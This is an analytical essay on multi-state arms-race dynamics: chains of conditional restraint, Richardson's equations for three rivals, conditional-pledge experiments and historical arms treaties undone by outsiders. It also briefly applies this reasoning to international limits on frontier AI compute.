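The United States and China can also keep a smaller deal without the others. India can join them, and Pakistan can join once India has. But India and Pakistan cannot keep a treaty alone, even if both governments want it and trust each other completely. India requires China's participation, so it would leave, and Pakistan would then leave because it requires India's.

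A refusal does more damage at the start of the chain than at the end. If Pakistan decided to race no matter what the others did, the procedure would remove Pakistan and stop. If the United States did so, the procedure would remove it, then China, then India, then Pakistan.

The links also show which other states a deal must include if it is to include a particular state. India is linked to China, and China to the United States, so the smallest deal that can include India has three members. The smallest that can include Pakistan has four.

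Extra conditions change which deals are possible:

| Conditions added to the chain | Groups that can hold |
|---|---|
| None | United States and China; those two with India; all four |
| China also requires India | United States, China and India; all four |
| India also requires Pakistan | United States and China; all four |
| Both of these | All four only |

If China also requires restraint from India, an agreement between Washington and Beijing is no longer enough for either of them. If instead India also requires restraint from Pakistan, the American–Chinese agreement can still hold, but India and Pakistan can only join it together. If both conditions apply, either all four states restrain themselves or none does.

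In general, a set of states is all-or-nothing when every state in it depends on every other, either directly or through other states. If one state does not depend on another, even indirectly, then it and all the states it depends on can make a deal without that other state. If A requires B, B requires C and C requires A, the three are all-or-nothing even though no two of them require each other. A one-way chain is never all-or-nothing. If A requires B and B requires C, but C requires neither, then B and C can make a deal without A.

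In the nuclear chain, China has shown little sign of making its restraint depend on India's. A chain in which India requires restraint from both China and Pakistan, but China does not require it from India, seems to fit the evidence best. The United States also has conditions for Russia, however. If the United States requires restraint from both Russia and China, and each of them requires it from the United States, then the smallest deal that any of these states can keep includes all three, and India and Pakistan have to wait for that deal.

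### How much trust a condition needs

So far each government has known what the others would do. Now suppose it can only estimate the chance, p, that every rival on its list will hold back. With the values in the first table, restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when p is 2/3 or more.

A formula that Morris gives for games of this kind produces the same figure. The state loses 2 − 0 = 2 by holding back alone and gains 4 − 3 = 1 by sharing restraint instead of racing ahead, so the required probability is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. A state that could limit the damage from a rival's defection would need less trust. If holding back alone were worth 1 instead of 0, an even chance would be enough.

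A state that lists one rival and gives it a 0.8 chance of complying will restrain itself, because restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. A state with two such rivals will race if their decisions are independent, even though it thinks each will probably comply. The chance that both comply is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes restraint worth 2.56 and racing 2.64. To restrain itself, the state would have to give each of two rivals about a 0.82 chance of complying, each of three 0.87, and each of five 0.92. If the two rivals would always make the same choice, as close allies might, the chance that both comply remains 0.8 and the state restrains itself.

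A long chain of conditions can be as harmful as a long list. Suppose the United States holds back with probability 0.85, and each later state holds back with probability 0.85 if the state it watches has done so, and otherwise races. China then holds back with probability 0.85², or 0.72, and India with probability 0.85³, or 0.61. China's 0.85 confidence in the United States and India's 0.72 confidence in China are enough for both to join. Pakistan watches only India, and it refuses because 0.61 is too low. India breaks its promise only 15 per cent of the time if China holds back, but Pakistan also bears the risk that the United States or China will race. If either American restraint or India's promise to follow China were certain, the probability that India holds back would rise to 0.72 and Pakistan would join.

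### How small doubts grow between two rivals

In a loop, each government is unsure of the other partly because it doesn't know how unsure the other is of it. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments that decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, each knowing its own cost of arming but not its rival's. Each government would almost certainly like it best if neither side built, but there is a very small chance that it would build regardless. Even that small chance can make an arms race certain.

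Suppose, for illustration, that a government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, that being unarmed against an armed rival brings a loss of 12, and that arming against an unarmed rival brings a gain of 0.1. Only the 1 per cent of governments with costs below 0.1 would arm whatever their rival did. But a 1 per cent risk of facing one of them makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost up to about 0.22, so 2.2 per cent would arm. At that higher risk 3.6 per cent would arm, then 5.3 per cent, and by the eighteenth step every government would.

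Baliga and Sjöström proved that the process continues until every government arms if F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost of arming c, where F(c) is the share of governments whose cost is c or less and d is the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival. The process can stop short if governments with low arming costs are rare enough. Few cabinets would reason through eighteen steps, so the certainty of the race depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. But a few steps of worrying about a rival's worries are enough to make a government noticeably less willing to hold back.

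The same paper finds that talking can make an arms race less likely, even though every government wants its rival unarmed and so has a reason to sound peaceful. Governments also want to avoid guessing wrong about their rival, and those of middling toughness care about this most. In Baliga and Sjöström's solution, the middling governments call themselves hawks. Peaceful governments call themselves doves, and so do the few that will arm regardless. Two self-declared hawks both refrain from building, since each has shown that it is not the kind that always arms. A self-declared hawk and a self-declared dove both build. When two self-declared doves meet, the peaceful ones refrain and take a small risk of being deceived. If the always-arming kind is rare enough, most meetings are between peaceful doves and the chance of an arms race falls close to zero.

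Reassurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side already knows that the other wants to arm. In the assurance game, it may be enough for one side to be transparent. Baliga and Sjöström note that the spiral requires mutual distrust and cannot take hold if everyone knows one government's preferences. In the basic nuclear chain, this kind of reassurance would matter between the United States and China, which form the only loop. India has to be able to trust China, but China does not need to be reassured about India.

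### Can a few states lead by example?

Morris asked when a behaviour that starts in a small group can spread to everyone. He modelled an infinite population in which each player observes a few neighbours and switches to whichever behaviour currently gives that player a better outcome. In this model, a behaviour cannot spread from a finite group to the whole population if players adopt it only when more than half of their neighbours already have, however the players are connected. With values of 4, 3, 2 and 0, restraint requires two-thirds of neighbours, so it cannot spread to everyone this way. Racing requires only one-third, and along a line of players it would spread from two adjacent racers to everyone.

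That pessimism depends on ties running both ways, which Morris acknowledged was a substantive assumption. Suppose India will show restraint only if two-thirds of the neighbours it watches do. If it gives China and Pakistan equal weight, China's restraint counts for only half, but if it watches only China, China's restraint is enough. One-way ties give India little bargaining power, as the nuclear record suggests, but they make it easier for restraint to pass down the chain once the United States and China have begun.

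Restraint and racing can also persist side by side. In Morris's model, this happens when each restrained player has at least two-thirds of its neighbours inside the restrained group, and each racing player has at least a third of its neighbours among the racers. A group of states could therefore hold back indefinitely while others raced, but only if its members worried mainly about one another.

### "I will move after you"

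A self-supporting group can keep a deal once it has one, but it may be unable to reach one if each member insists on moving second. The United States and China might each truthfully announce that they will stop once the other has stopped, and then neither would stop. Schelling described people trapped in a bad outcome in this way, with "everyone waiting for the others to switch".

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a small difference in people's conditions for joining can change what the whole group does. His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot alone, one will join if there is already one rioter, one if there are two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins in, and soon everybody is rioting. But if the person who needs one rioter is replaced by somebody who needs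 two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter warned against inferring people's preferences from what the group ends up doing. By the same reasoning, many governments may want to restrain themselves even if none does.

Granovetter's process starts with nobody taking part and adds people whose requirements others have already met. The elimination procedure starts with everyone and removes those whose requirements aren't met. In the second crowd, Granovetter's process ends with one rioter, while elimination keeps all 100, because each person sees 99 others rioting and continues. States that wait for others to meet their conditions before acting can reach only the smaller outcome, and if every state needs another to go first, no state restrains itself.

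A lucky accident might help. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that, in Granovetter's model, a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the result less sensitive to such gaps. In the second crowd, everyone would join in if one other person broke a window on impulse. A state can also move first deliberately. With the values used here, the state that goes first is worse off by 2 for as long as it restrains alone and better off by 2 for as long as both do. If it were certain that the other would follow, it would gain overall whenever it expected to spend more time restraining together than alone. But it might be wrong about the other state and give up its position for nothing.

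Communication reduces that danger. *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* (Chwe, 2000) models people who use a network to tell each other whether they are willing to take part. In the smallest networks that let them coordinate, people fall into stages, from initial adopters to late ones. People in each stage have to hear about the earlier stages, and they need *common knowledge* within their own. They must all know that everyone in the stage is willing, all know that they all know it, and so on.

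In the basic nuclear chain, the United States and China would form the first stage and would have to talk to each other. India would only need reliable news about them, and Pakistan would only need reliable news about all three. If the conditions joined all four states in loops, they would form a single stage, and separate bilateral channels might not be enough. Chwe (1996) found in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* that cliques, in which everybody talks to everybody, provide the necessary common knowledge. A four-country conference would be a clique.

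Chwe also attributed the fragility in Schelling's and Granovetter's models largely to the assumption that communication is never two-way. Governments talk back and forth, so their agreements should be less fragile than the crowd behavior Granovetter modeled. *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering* (Feri, Charness and colleagues, 2021) offers some laboratory support for this. Participants played a difficult coordination game on networks of eight, and free-form chat beforehand helped them greatly.

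### Pledges that take effect together

States can avoid the problem of going first by making conditional promises that take effect together. Each state deposits a promise to show restraint if certain others do. A depositary then uses the elimination procedure to find the largest group of states whose conditions all hold, and puts their promises into force. If the United States and China each deposit a promise that depends on the other, both promises take effect. If only one of them deposits a promise, neither owes anything. Some treaties work similarly, with obligations that begin only after certain states have ratified.

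*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested such a rule with 195 people at Heidelberg University, who played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, each player either kept 10 points or put them into a common project, and every contribution gave 6 points to each member of the group. A contributor gave up 10 points and got 6 back, so a selfish player would never contribute. Yet each player would earn 30 points if all five contributed and only 10 if nobody did.

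In some groups, players chose only whether to contribute. In the others, players could say "only if at least k others do", and a computer selected the largest set of contributors that met everyone's terms. If three players each required two others to contribute, one required four and one refused, the three contributed. If three players each required three others and the remaining two refused, nobody contributed.

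The two kinds of group contributed at similar rates in the early rounds, but over the last ten rounds, groups with conditional pledges contributed 93 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. In a second version, each player had a one in five chance of getting no benefit from the project, and players did not know who would get none. Among those who did benefit, the figures were 81 and 53 per cent.

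Conditional pledges worked because they made individual players indispensable. Suppose four players each pledge to contribute only if three others do, and a fifth refuses. The four earn 24 points each and the fifth earns 34. But if one of the four drops out, the other three conditions fail and everyone earns only 10, so the player who left loses 14 points. An agreement that collapses when any member leaves can therefore be quite stable if all the members understand this. But one member's mistake can also end it. In the version with hidden types, some players tried to free-ride towards the end and brought their group's contributions down to zero.

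Later work has mostly supported the result. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, reported that every stable outcome in their experiment matched their theory, which predicts that groups settle on efficient outcomes, where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, players could offer different amounts, in the form "x units if the total reaches y". When they knew each other's situation, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient. Waiting for others in real time seems to work less well. In *Cycles of Conditional Cooperation in a Real-Time Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, players could watch others contribute before giving more. Only about a fifth of the plays showed conditional cooperation, and contributions declined.

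A unanimous vote can also bind everyone together, but the evidence for it is less consistent. *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game* (Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer, 2014) found that a binding unanimous vote raised total contributions when a group had to reach an uncertain target. Reischmann cites a 1988 experiment by Banks and colleagues in which a unanimity requirement seemed to lower contributions. Unanimity suits a group of states whose deal works only if all of them join. In the basic nuclear chain, it would let Pakistan veto an agreement that the other three states could keep without it, whereas the largest-group rule would let those three go ahead.

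The experiments were more favourable to conditional pledges than international politics would be. The players were mostly students with a few euros at stake. The computer carried out every pledge, so nobody could promise and then cheat, which is why the rule worked even in a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty depositary cannot make a government close a laboratory. Without enforcement, simultaneous pledges solve the problem of who goes first only for states that would willingly stay restrained afterwards.

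### Partial restraint, cheating and changing conditions

The self-supporting group rule treats every state as either racing or holding back. Governments more often argue about ceilings, and three rivals may find no set of ceilings that suits them all, even if each is willing to accept one. The rule also assumes that one racing rival is enough to break a state's condition, but a more tolerant government might agree to restrain if any three of its four rivals do. The procedure still works with such conditions. It strikes out each state that has too few rivals left in the group to meet its condition, and it may well leave a larger group.

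Cheating is harder to account for. In a true assurance game, no state wants to race secretly while its rivals hold back, so the rule needs no inspectors. But real governments can be wrong about each other's preferences, and an election or a coup can change those preferences. Schelling suggested in a footnote that the wish to carry a weapon only if others do might also apply to nations and nuclear weapons. He pointed out that if the weapons are hidden, nobody can tell how many others are armed. He thought reliable checks could help even where nobody could ban the weapons themselves.

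Finally, the lists can change after the states have signed. Suppose all four states are keeping a deal and the United States becomes worried about a fifth, which is racing. Once the United States adds that state to its list, the procedure strikes out the United States, then China, India and Pakistan, even though none of the four has broken a promise.

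## Why limits that suit each pair of rivals can fail for three

Governments mostly bargain over how much of a weapon each may have, so restraint is usually a matter of degree rather than the yes-or-no choice assumed for self-supporting groups. The best-known model of how rivals' arms levels affect each other is a set of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker. He began trying to describe the causes of war mathematically while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

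### Two states settle, three race

Let x and y be the arms levels of two rival states. Richardson's equation for the first state is:

Rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster the state builds, and k is the strength of this effect. The term −ax is the burden of the state's own arms, which cost money and exhaust the country, so a large arsenal slows its own growth. The constant g, which Richardson called grievance, is a push that does not depend on anyone's arms. It is negative for a state that is content. The second state has an equation of the same form.

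Suppose the two states are identical and both have level x. Each level then grows at the rate (k − a)x + g. If g is positive and k is below a, the burden eventually offsets the reaction and g, and both levels settle at g/(a − k). If k is above a, the burden never offsets them and both levels grow without limit. With a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 1, each level settles at 2.5.

If a third identical state joins, each state reacts to two rivals, so its growth rate becomes (2k − a)x + g, and the three settle only if 2k is below a. With the same numbers, 2k is 1.2, so all three grow without limit, eventually doubling about every three and a half years if the rates are annual. Any two of them would still settle at 2.5 without the third, since no state has become more hostile or more easily frightened. Four such states would settle only if k were below a third of a.

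Richardson made this point in *Arms and Insecurity*, published posthumously in 1960 and quoted in *When Lanchester met Richardson* (MacKay, 2018). He wrote that if each pair among three nations is unstable, the triplet is "necessarily unstable", but that three stable pairs may also form an unstable triplet. A government that checks its relationship with each rival separately could therefore find each one stable and still be heading for a race.

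Real rivals are not identical, and the outcome depends heavily on who reacts to whom. Russia and China currently seem to worry much more about the United States than about each other. If they ignored each other completely, and every other reaction stayed at 0.6, the three would settle rather than race, with the United States at 7.9 and the others at 5.7 each. Even then, the American level would be three times what it would be with one rival. If Russia and China began to react to each other with a strength of more than 0.28, less than half the strength of their reaction to the United States, all three would race.

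Such a change happened during the Cold War. *Triangular Nuclear Competitions* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2015) attributes the instability of the Cold War triangle to shifting allegiances: Moscow and Beijing colluded at first, then became bitter rivals and fought on their border. A third state can also calm the other two. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) allows some reactions to be negative, as when an ally's weapons reduce a state's need for its own or a peacekeeper's involvement lowers both sides' arms levels.

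### Restraint that starts at the head of a chain

A one-way chain always settles, however strong the reactions are. The state at the head reacts to nobody, so its level settles at g/a. The next state then reacts to a constant level, so it settles too, and so on down the chain. With a = 1 and k = 0.6, each follower's final level is g plus 0.6 times the final level of the state above it. If the leader permanently cuts its level by 1, the levels of the next three states eventually fall by 0.6, 0.36 and 0.22.

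The leader gets these reductions without negotiating for them, but they shrink at each step, and the last state barely cuts at all. A cut by the last state has no effect on the states above it. Build-ups fade in the same way, so they do less damage under graded reactions than under yes-or-no conditions, where one refusal by the leader ends restraint by every state below it. The fading depends on k being below 1. If k were 1.2, the same cut would lead the followers to cut by 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73, and an equal increase would lead them to build up by the same amounts.

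The United States and China form a loop at the head of the nuclear chain, which amplifies the effect of American restraint. Suppose the two react to each other, India reacts to China, and Pakistan reacts to India, all with a strength of 0.6. If the American push g falls by 1, the American level eventually falls by 1.56, because China's reduction allows a further American one. China's level falls by 0.94, India's by 0.56 and Pakistan's by 0.34. But if Russia joins the loop and all three great powers react to one another with the same strength, their levels keep rising, and India and Pakistan keep raising theirs in response. An American president who wanted to start restraint down the chain would first have to bring the rivalry with both Russia and China under control.

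If India also reacts to Pakistan, as Krepon thinks it does, there is a second loop at the bottom, which raises both countries' levels but does not by itself start a race. Four states in a line, each reacting equally to its immediate neighbours, would still settle if k were 0.6, with the middle two at 40 and the outer two at 25. Three states in a triangle with the same reactions would not settle.

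### When states want to match two rivals at once

Before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which Smith gives as a historical example of a reaction rule. Only one country at a time can comfortably have such a policy. Let three states have levels x, y and z. If the first insists on at least y + z and the second on at least x + z, adding the two demands gives x + y ≥ x + y + 2z, so both can be met only if z is zero. If the third also insists on matching the other two combined, x and y must be zero too.

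A state that wants to match all its rivals combined wants half of all the weapons in the group, and no more than two states can each have half. In general, a state that wants r times its rivals' combined level wants a share of r/(1 + r), and ceilings can satisfy every state only if these shares add up to no more than 1. Three states that each wanted only half of what the other two had combined would each want a third, so equal ceilings would suit them all.

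The same difficulty appears when levels change over time. Richardson also considered states that react to the gap between a rival's level and their own. Two such states always settle, because the gap closes as they become equal. But if each of three equal states compares itself with the other two combined, each is still behind by one rival's whole arsenal, and they settle only if the reaction is weaker than the burden. Hunter (1980) found in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* that an all-against-all race grows without limit as each country fears an alliance of the other two.

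### Deterring Russia and China together

American strategists call their version of this the two-nuclear-peer problem, and CNAS's *Charting the New Nuclear Age* offers scenarios for it. China does not yet have as many warheads as the United States or Russia. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600, with more in production. In *Andrew Krepinevich on how China’s nuclear ambitions will change deterrence*, Krepinevich thinks it may have 1,550 or more by the mid-2030s, which was the American and Russian limit under New START until the treaty lapsed in February 2026. According to CISAC's *What comes after New START?*, Washington wants the next agreement to include China and to limit all Russian warheads.

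Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* argues that equal nuclear ceilings for the United States, Russia and China have no "stable resting point". The United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and Russia and China would not accept a combined total below that of American, British and French forces.

Taken literally, these demands can all be met. If the United States had 1,500 warheads and Russia and China had 1,200 each, neither would match the United States, and together they would have more than the three Western powers. The demands become incompatible if Russia insists on equality with the United States, which it had under New START, and China refuses to accept less than Russia. The main obstacle is therefore that some state must accept a permanently smaller arsenal than a rival's, and China, whose arsenal is smaller now, is expanding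 it.

Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and reached only modest agreements. China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Risk reduction, the subject of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), is easier because three governments can make accidental war less likely without agreeing on a ratio between their arsenals.

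People in Washington disagree partly about what standard the US nuclear arsenal should meet. Some want it to be larger than Russia's and China's combined. The National Interest's *America Must Prepare for the Coming Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* calls that a tragic mistake, because paying for it would badly weaken conventional forces. It proposes instead an arsenal that could survive an attack by one rival, retaliate, and still deter the other. In October 2026 Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, argued that the Trump administration would be right to load more warheads onto US missiles, while Giltner (2026), in *No, the US Doesn’t Need More Nuclear Weapons*, warned that the president's change in policy would bring graver risks. The Quincy Institute maintains that nuclear cooperation still benefits all three powers.

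A government that only needs a certain number of its warheads to survive an attack doesn't have to match anyone's arsenal. Three states can all meet that standard at once if their weapons are hard to find, as on submarines at sea. Ratios matter again for missiles in fixed silos, because two attackers together can destroy more silos than one. So the impossibility result applies to states that compare their arsenals with those of their rivals, and having three nuclear powers does not by itself make limits impossible.

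Kroenig gives some evidence that states often do not count this way. The United States has not tried to match Russia's nonstrategic (mostly short-range) weapons, and China was content with a small deterrent for decades. Arms races of this kind had usually not happened, but Kroenig warned in 2022 that the three powers might be entering one.

### Zero as an easier number

Three states that each want to match the other two combined can agree only on zero. Zero also has practical advantages. Negotiators do not have to decide how many bombers equal one submarine, who deserves the larger share, or how to adjust the ratio when a fourth state arrives. An inspector who finds one warhead has found a violation, whereas proving a violation of a 1,000-warhead ceiling requires finding 1,001. A state that rejects a freeze because it would be stuck in second place, as China did in 1982, would have the same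 rank as every other state at zero.

The main objection to a ban is that cheating gives a state the greatest advantage when its rivals have no warheads. Hiding ten warheads under a ceiling of 1,000 gives it an advantage of 1 per cent, but if its rivals have none, those ten could let it threaten them without fear of nuclear retaliation. A government might therefore reasonably accept imperfect inspection for a high ceiling but not for a ban.

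Banning warheads entirely would also move the competition from arsenals to factories. If the ban collapsed, a state that could build 100 warheads a year would match the combined output of two rivals that could each build 50. The rivals would know this before they signed. If each of the three wanted to be able to rebuild as fast as the other two combined, then by the same arithmetic none could have factories either.

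States can't realistically give up the capacity to build advanced AI, because chips, data centres and engineers have too many ordinary uses. If the United States and China both renounced frontier AI but kept their machines, the United States could restart with about five times China's compute, based on their 2025 shares. China would probably want limits on the machines as well as the models, and the two governments would again have to negotiate a ratio of compute.

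Richardson doubted that disarmament would last unless the states were also satisfied. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explain that when x and y are both zero, each state's level changes at the rate g, so any state with a remaining grievance starts to build again. If the states are content, so that g is negative, their levels can stay at zero, but whether they get there may depend on where they start. With a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = −1, three states that begin at 4 each come down to zero. If they begin at 6 each, they race, although they are just as content. This is an argument for agreeing limits early, before existing arsenals are large enough to drive further building.

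### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on the arms race before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each annual increase against the average of the two years' totals, and the four points lay close to a straight line, a fit he called "marvelously good". The slope implied that k exceeded a by about 0.73 per year.

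The test had only four points and, more seriously, could not show whether the alliances were reacting to each other. Richardson added the two alliances' budgets together, and the sum depends only on the difference between k and a. The budgets would have grown in the same way if neither alliance had reacted to the other and each had built faster the more it already had. Smith notes more generally that exponential growth can come from a military-industrial complex inside each country, or from two countries both responding to a third.

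From the start, Richardson claimed only that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and later tests have given them little support. Smith reports that most surveys find limited evidence of stable equations of this type, and that the estimates are sensitive to how researchers measure military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. Beckmann and colleagues tried the equations on news reports of the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from 1998 to 2000 and found that the data contradicted an important prediction.

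The three-state result is therefore better taken as a warning that a rivalry that looks safe between two countries may not be safe when a third joins. Figures like 0.6 are not suitable for forecasting. The ratio result does not depend on the equations. It requires only that governments insist on matching their rivals combined, but Kroenig's examples suggest that they often settle for less.

Several of Richardson's assumptions look wrong for AI. He assumed that each state has a level that its rivals can see. This is doubtful even for armies, since military spending is an input and countries differ in how much capability they get for their money. It is more doubtful for AI, because a better training method can raise capability without any new chips. A government that counts its rival's chips may see no change while the rival pulls ahead, and would then have to react to a guess about the rival's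 capability.

He also assumed that arms are a burden, but AI earns money, and some of that money pays for more AI. If a state's AI level speeds up its own growth, a is negative, and the level never settles even if the state has no rivals. Civilian demand also adds to g, and reassurance from a rival would not remove it. A government that wanted to restrain frontier AI would have to overcome commercial pressure at home as well as its fear of other states.

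Smith describes an argument by Brito and Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for military technologies with increasing returns, where each addition yields more than the last. AI that helps build its successors seems to be such a technology. This kind of competition can settle at more than one level, so an agreement might move the states from a high level to a low one that they would then keep. But increasing returns also strengthen whoever leads, and push weaker states towards other means of attack, such as terrorism.

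Another difference is that copying, as well as the fear in Richardson's model, helps AI developers keep up with a leader. This makes restraint by the leader more useful, because a pause would slow a follower for a while, as in Gan's model, even if the follower's government felt no safer and had promised nothing.

The arithmetic of ratios would apply to AI if governments agreed to count compute. With only two countries far ahead, equal limits could satisfy both if each only wanted to match the other, though the United States would have to give up a large lead. If a third country caught up and each then wanted to match the other two combined, no limits above zero would satisfy all three.

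## Two-party and small-group arms treaties undone by outsiders

Since 1900, several groups of rivals have limited their weapons while an outsider remained free to build. The limits in the five cases below have all ended. The best test of the outsider's responsibility is whether the members would have kept their limits if it had built nothing. By that test, outsiders did much to end the South American limits before the First World War and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. They mattered less to the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936 and the ban on intermediate-range missiles, which members abandoned or broke for their own reasons. The treaty on missile defence falls in between.

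### Argentina, Chile and Brazil's battleships

In the 1890s a border dispute led Argentina and Chile to compete in buying warships. They stopped in May 1902 by signing the Pacts of May in Santiago. They accepted arbitration of their disputes, agreed to get rid of the warships they had on order in Europe, and disarmed some they already had. For five years neither would buy another warship without giving the other 18 months' notice. Britain bought Chile's two unfinished battleships, and Japan bought Argentina's two cruisers.

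Brazil had no part in the pacts. Its navy had fallen behind during its neighbours' race, and in 1904 its legislature voted money to catch up. Two years later Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which made older battleships obsolete, so Brazil changed its plans and ordered three ships of the new type. The first two entered service in 1910.

Argentina ordered two dreadnoughts in 1910 and Chile ordered two in 1911. The Argentine ships displaced 27,500 tons each, nearly 50% more than the Brazilian ones, and the Chilean ships were slightly larger still. Brazil ran short of money, its enthusiasm waned, and it sold its unfinished third dreadnought to the Ottoman Empire.

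Brazil's order is the obvious reason Argentina started buying again, and Chile was probably watching Argentina at least as closely as Brazil. But the five-year limits were due to expire in 1907, the year work began on Brazil's ships, and HMS Dreadnought gave every navy a reason to replace its fleet. Without Brazil, the two countries might have renewed their limits, or bought fewer and smaller ships. Brazil ordered its ships partly because Argentina and Chile had built up their navies before agreeing to stop, which left Brazil behind both of them. Argentina and Chile still did not go to war, which was the pacts' other achievement.

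### The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

The Washington treaty of 1922 capped the total battleship tonnage of five powers. Britain and the United States could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty set no total for cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the competition moved to those. France and Italy declined to join talks about them in Geneva in 1927, but the talks failed because Britain and the United States quarrelled over cruisers.

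In London in 1930, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on totals for the smaller ships. France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but refused the part that set these totals. Italy wanted the right to a fleet as large as France's. France had to defend an Atlantic coast and an empire as well as the Mediterranean, and would not accept equality without a British security guarantee, which Britain refused to give.

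Britain therefore had a ceiling on its smaller ships while two neighbours had none. To address this, the negotiators added an *escalator clause*, which lets members exceed their limits if an outsider builds up. If a member thought new construction by a power outside this part of the treaty materially affected its security, it could tell the others how much more tonnage it needed and why, and then build it. The others could increase theirs in proportion. Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it was due to scrap, which entitled the United States and Japan to keep more ships too.

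Japan, a member, damaged the treaties far more than France or Italy did. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and in January 1936 it walked out of the next London conference. It did not leave because of shipbuilding by outsiders. Its navy objected to having a smaller quota than the American and British navies, and Japan's conquest of Manchuria had already set it against both countries.

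The preamble of the 1936 *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* names only the United States, France and Britain. They gave up on limiting fleet totals and instead limited the size of each ship, to 35,000 tons for a battleship and 23,000 for an aircraft carrier. Battleship guns were limited to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 if Japan did not accept the lower figure by April 1937, which it did not. The treaty had no equivalent rule for tonnage. In 1938 Japan refused to say what it was building, and the three members raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons after more diplomacy, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. Raising a limit in response to an outsider works poorly when members have to guess what the outsider is doing. In this case, Japan had already begun the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

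Meanwhile, Britain tried to bring outsiders in one at a time. In June 1935 Germany agreed to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's, whatever other countries built. If other countries' construction was exceptional, Germany could ask Britain to reconsider the limit, but it had no automatic right to more ships. Formally, this made German restraint independent of French and Soviet shipbuilding. But German shipyards were years away from reaching 35 per cent, so the promise restrained Germany little, and Hitler renounced it in April 1939 after Britain guaranteed Poland's independence.

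Britain next wanted Germany and the Soviet Union to accept the size limits of the 1936 treaty. Germany would accept them only if the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union would not limit its Pacific fleet while Japan was free to build. This chain of conditions depended on Japan, which had promised nothing. The negotiators got around this by treating the Far East separately in the Soviet agreement, which Britain signed on the same day in July 1937 as its agreement with Germany. The Soviet Union did not have to report ships built in the Far East for its Pacific fleet, and could exceed the size limits for that fleet if Japan exceeded them.

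The exemption secured two signatures but little restraint. In 1938 the Soviet Union began building battleships in Leningrad and on the Black Sea, far from Japan. At about 59,000 tons, they were well above even the raised limit. Germany declared the Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but it displaced more than 41,000.

### Missile defence and the threat from third states

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide defences against long-range missiles, because each expected such defences to make the other build more missiles to get through them. Each could still protect two areas, and from 1974 only one, with up to 100 interceptors.

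In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His government cited the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and to terrorists, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. Iran and North Korea, which had fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, were particular concerns. The treaty allowed either side to leave if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar clause.

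Neither North Korea nor Iran could hit the American mainland with a missile in 2002. Many Republicans had wanted a national missile defence since the early 1980s, and would probably have pressed to leave the ABM Treaty even without a threat from either country. But a shield against a few North Korean missiles was much easier to justify, technically and diplomatically, than one against Russia's thousands of warheads. North Korea and Iran gave Bush a reason to withdraw that did not depend on hostility to Russia, and without it he might have stayed in the treaty.

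Russia responded mildly. It declared itself no longer bound by START II, a treaty that had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. But it had already signed a new agreement with Bush to reduce deployed warheads.

China had more to lose from the end of the ABM Treaty, because in 2002 it had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland. It had never joined the treaty, but the treaty protected it by leaving the United States without a national shield against Chinese missiles as well as Russian ones. The Diplomat's *Triangles of Instability* describes China's later work on manoeuvring hypersonic gliders and on missiles with several separately aimed warheads as a way to counter American defences. It adds that both make India less sure that its own weapons would survive an attack.

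By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the ABM Treaty had allowed at one site, though the treaty had also banned any system that covered the whole country. China had to plan for more than 44 because no agreement now limited how many the United States could add. North Korea's missiles had helped end a treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of that treaty gave China a reason to arm.

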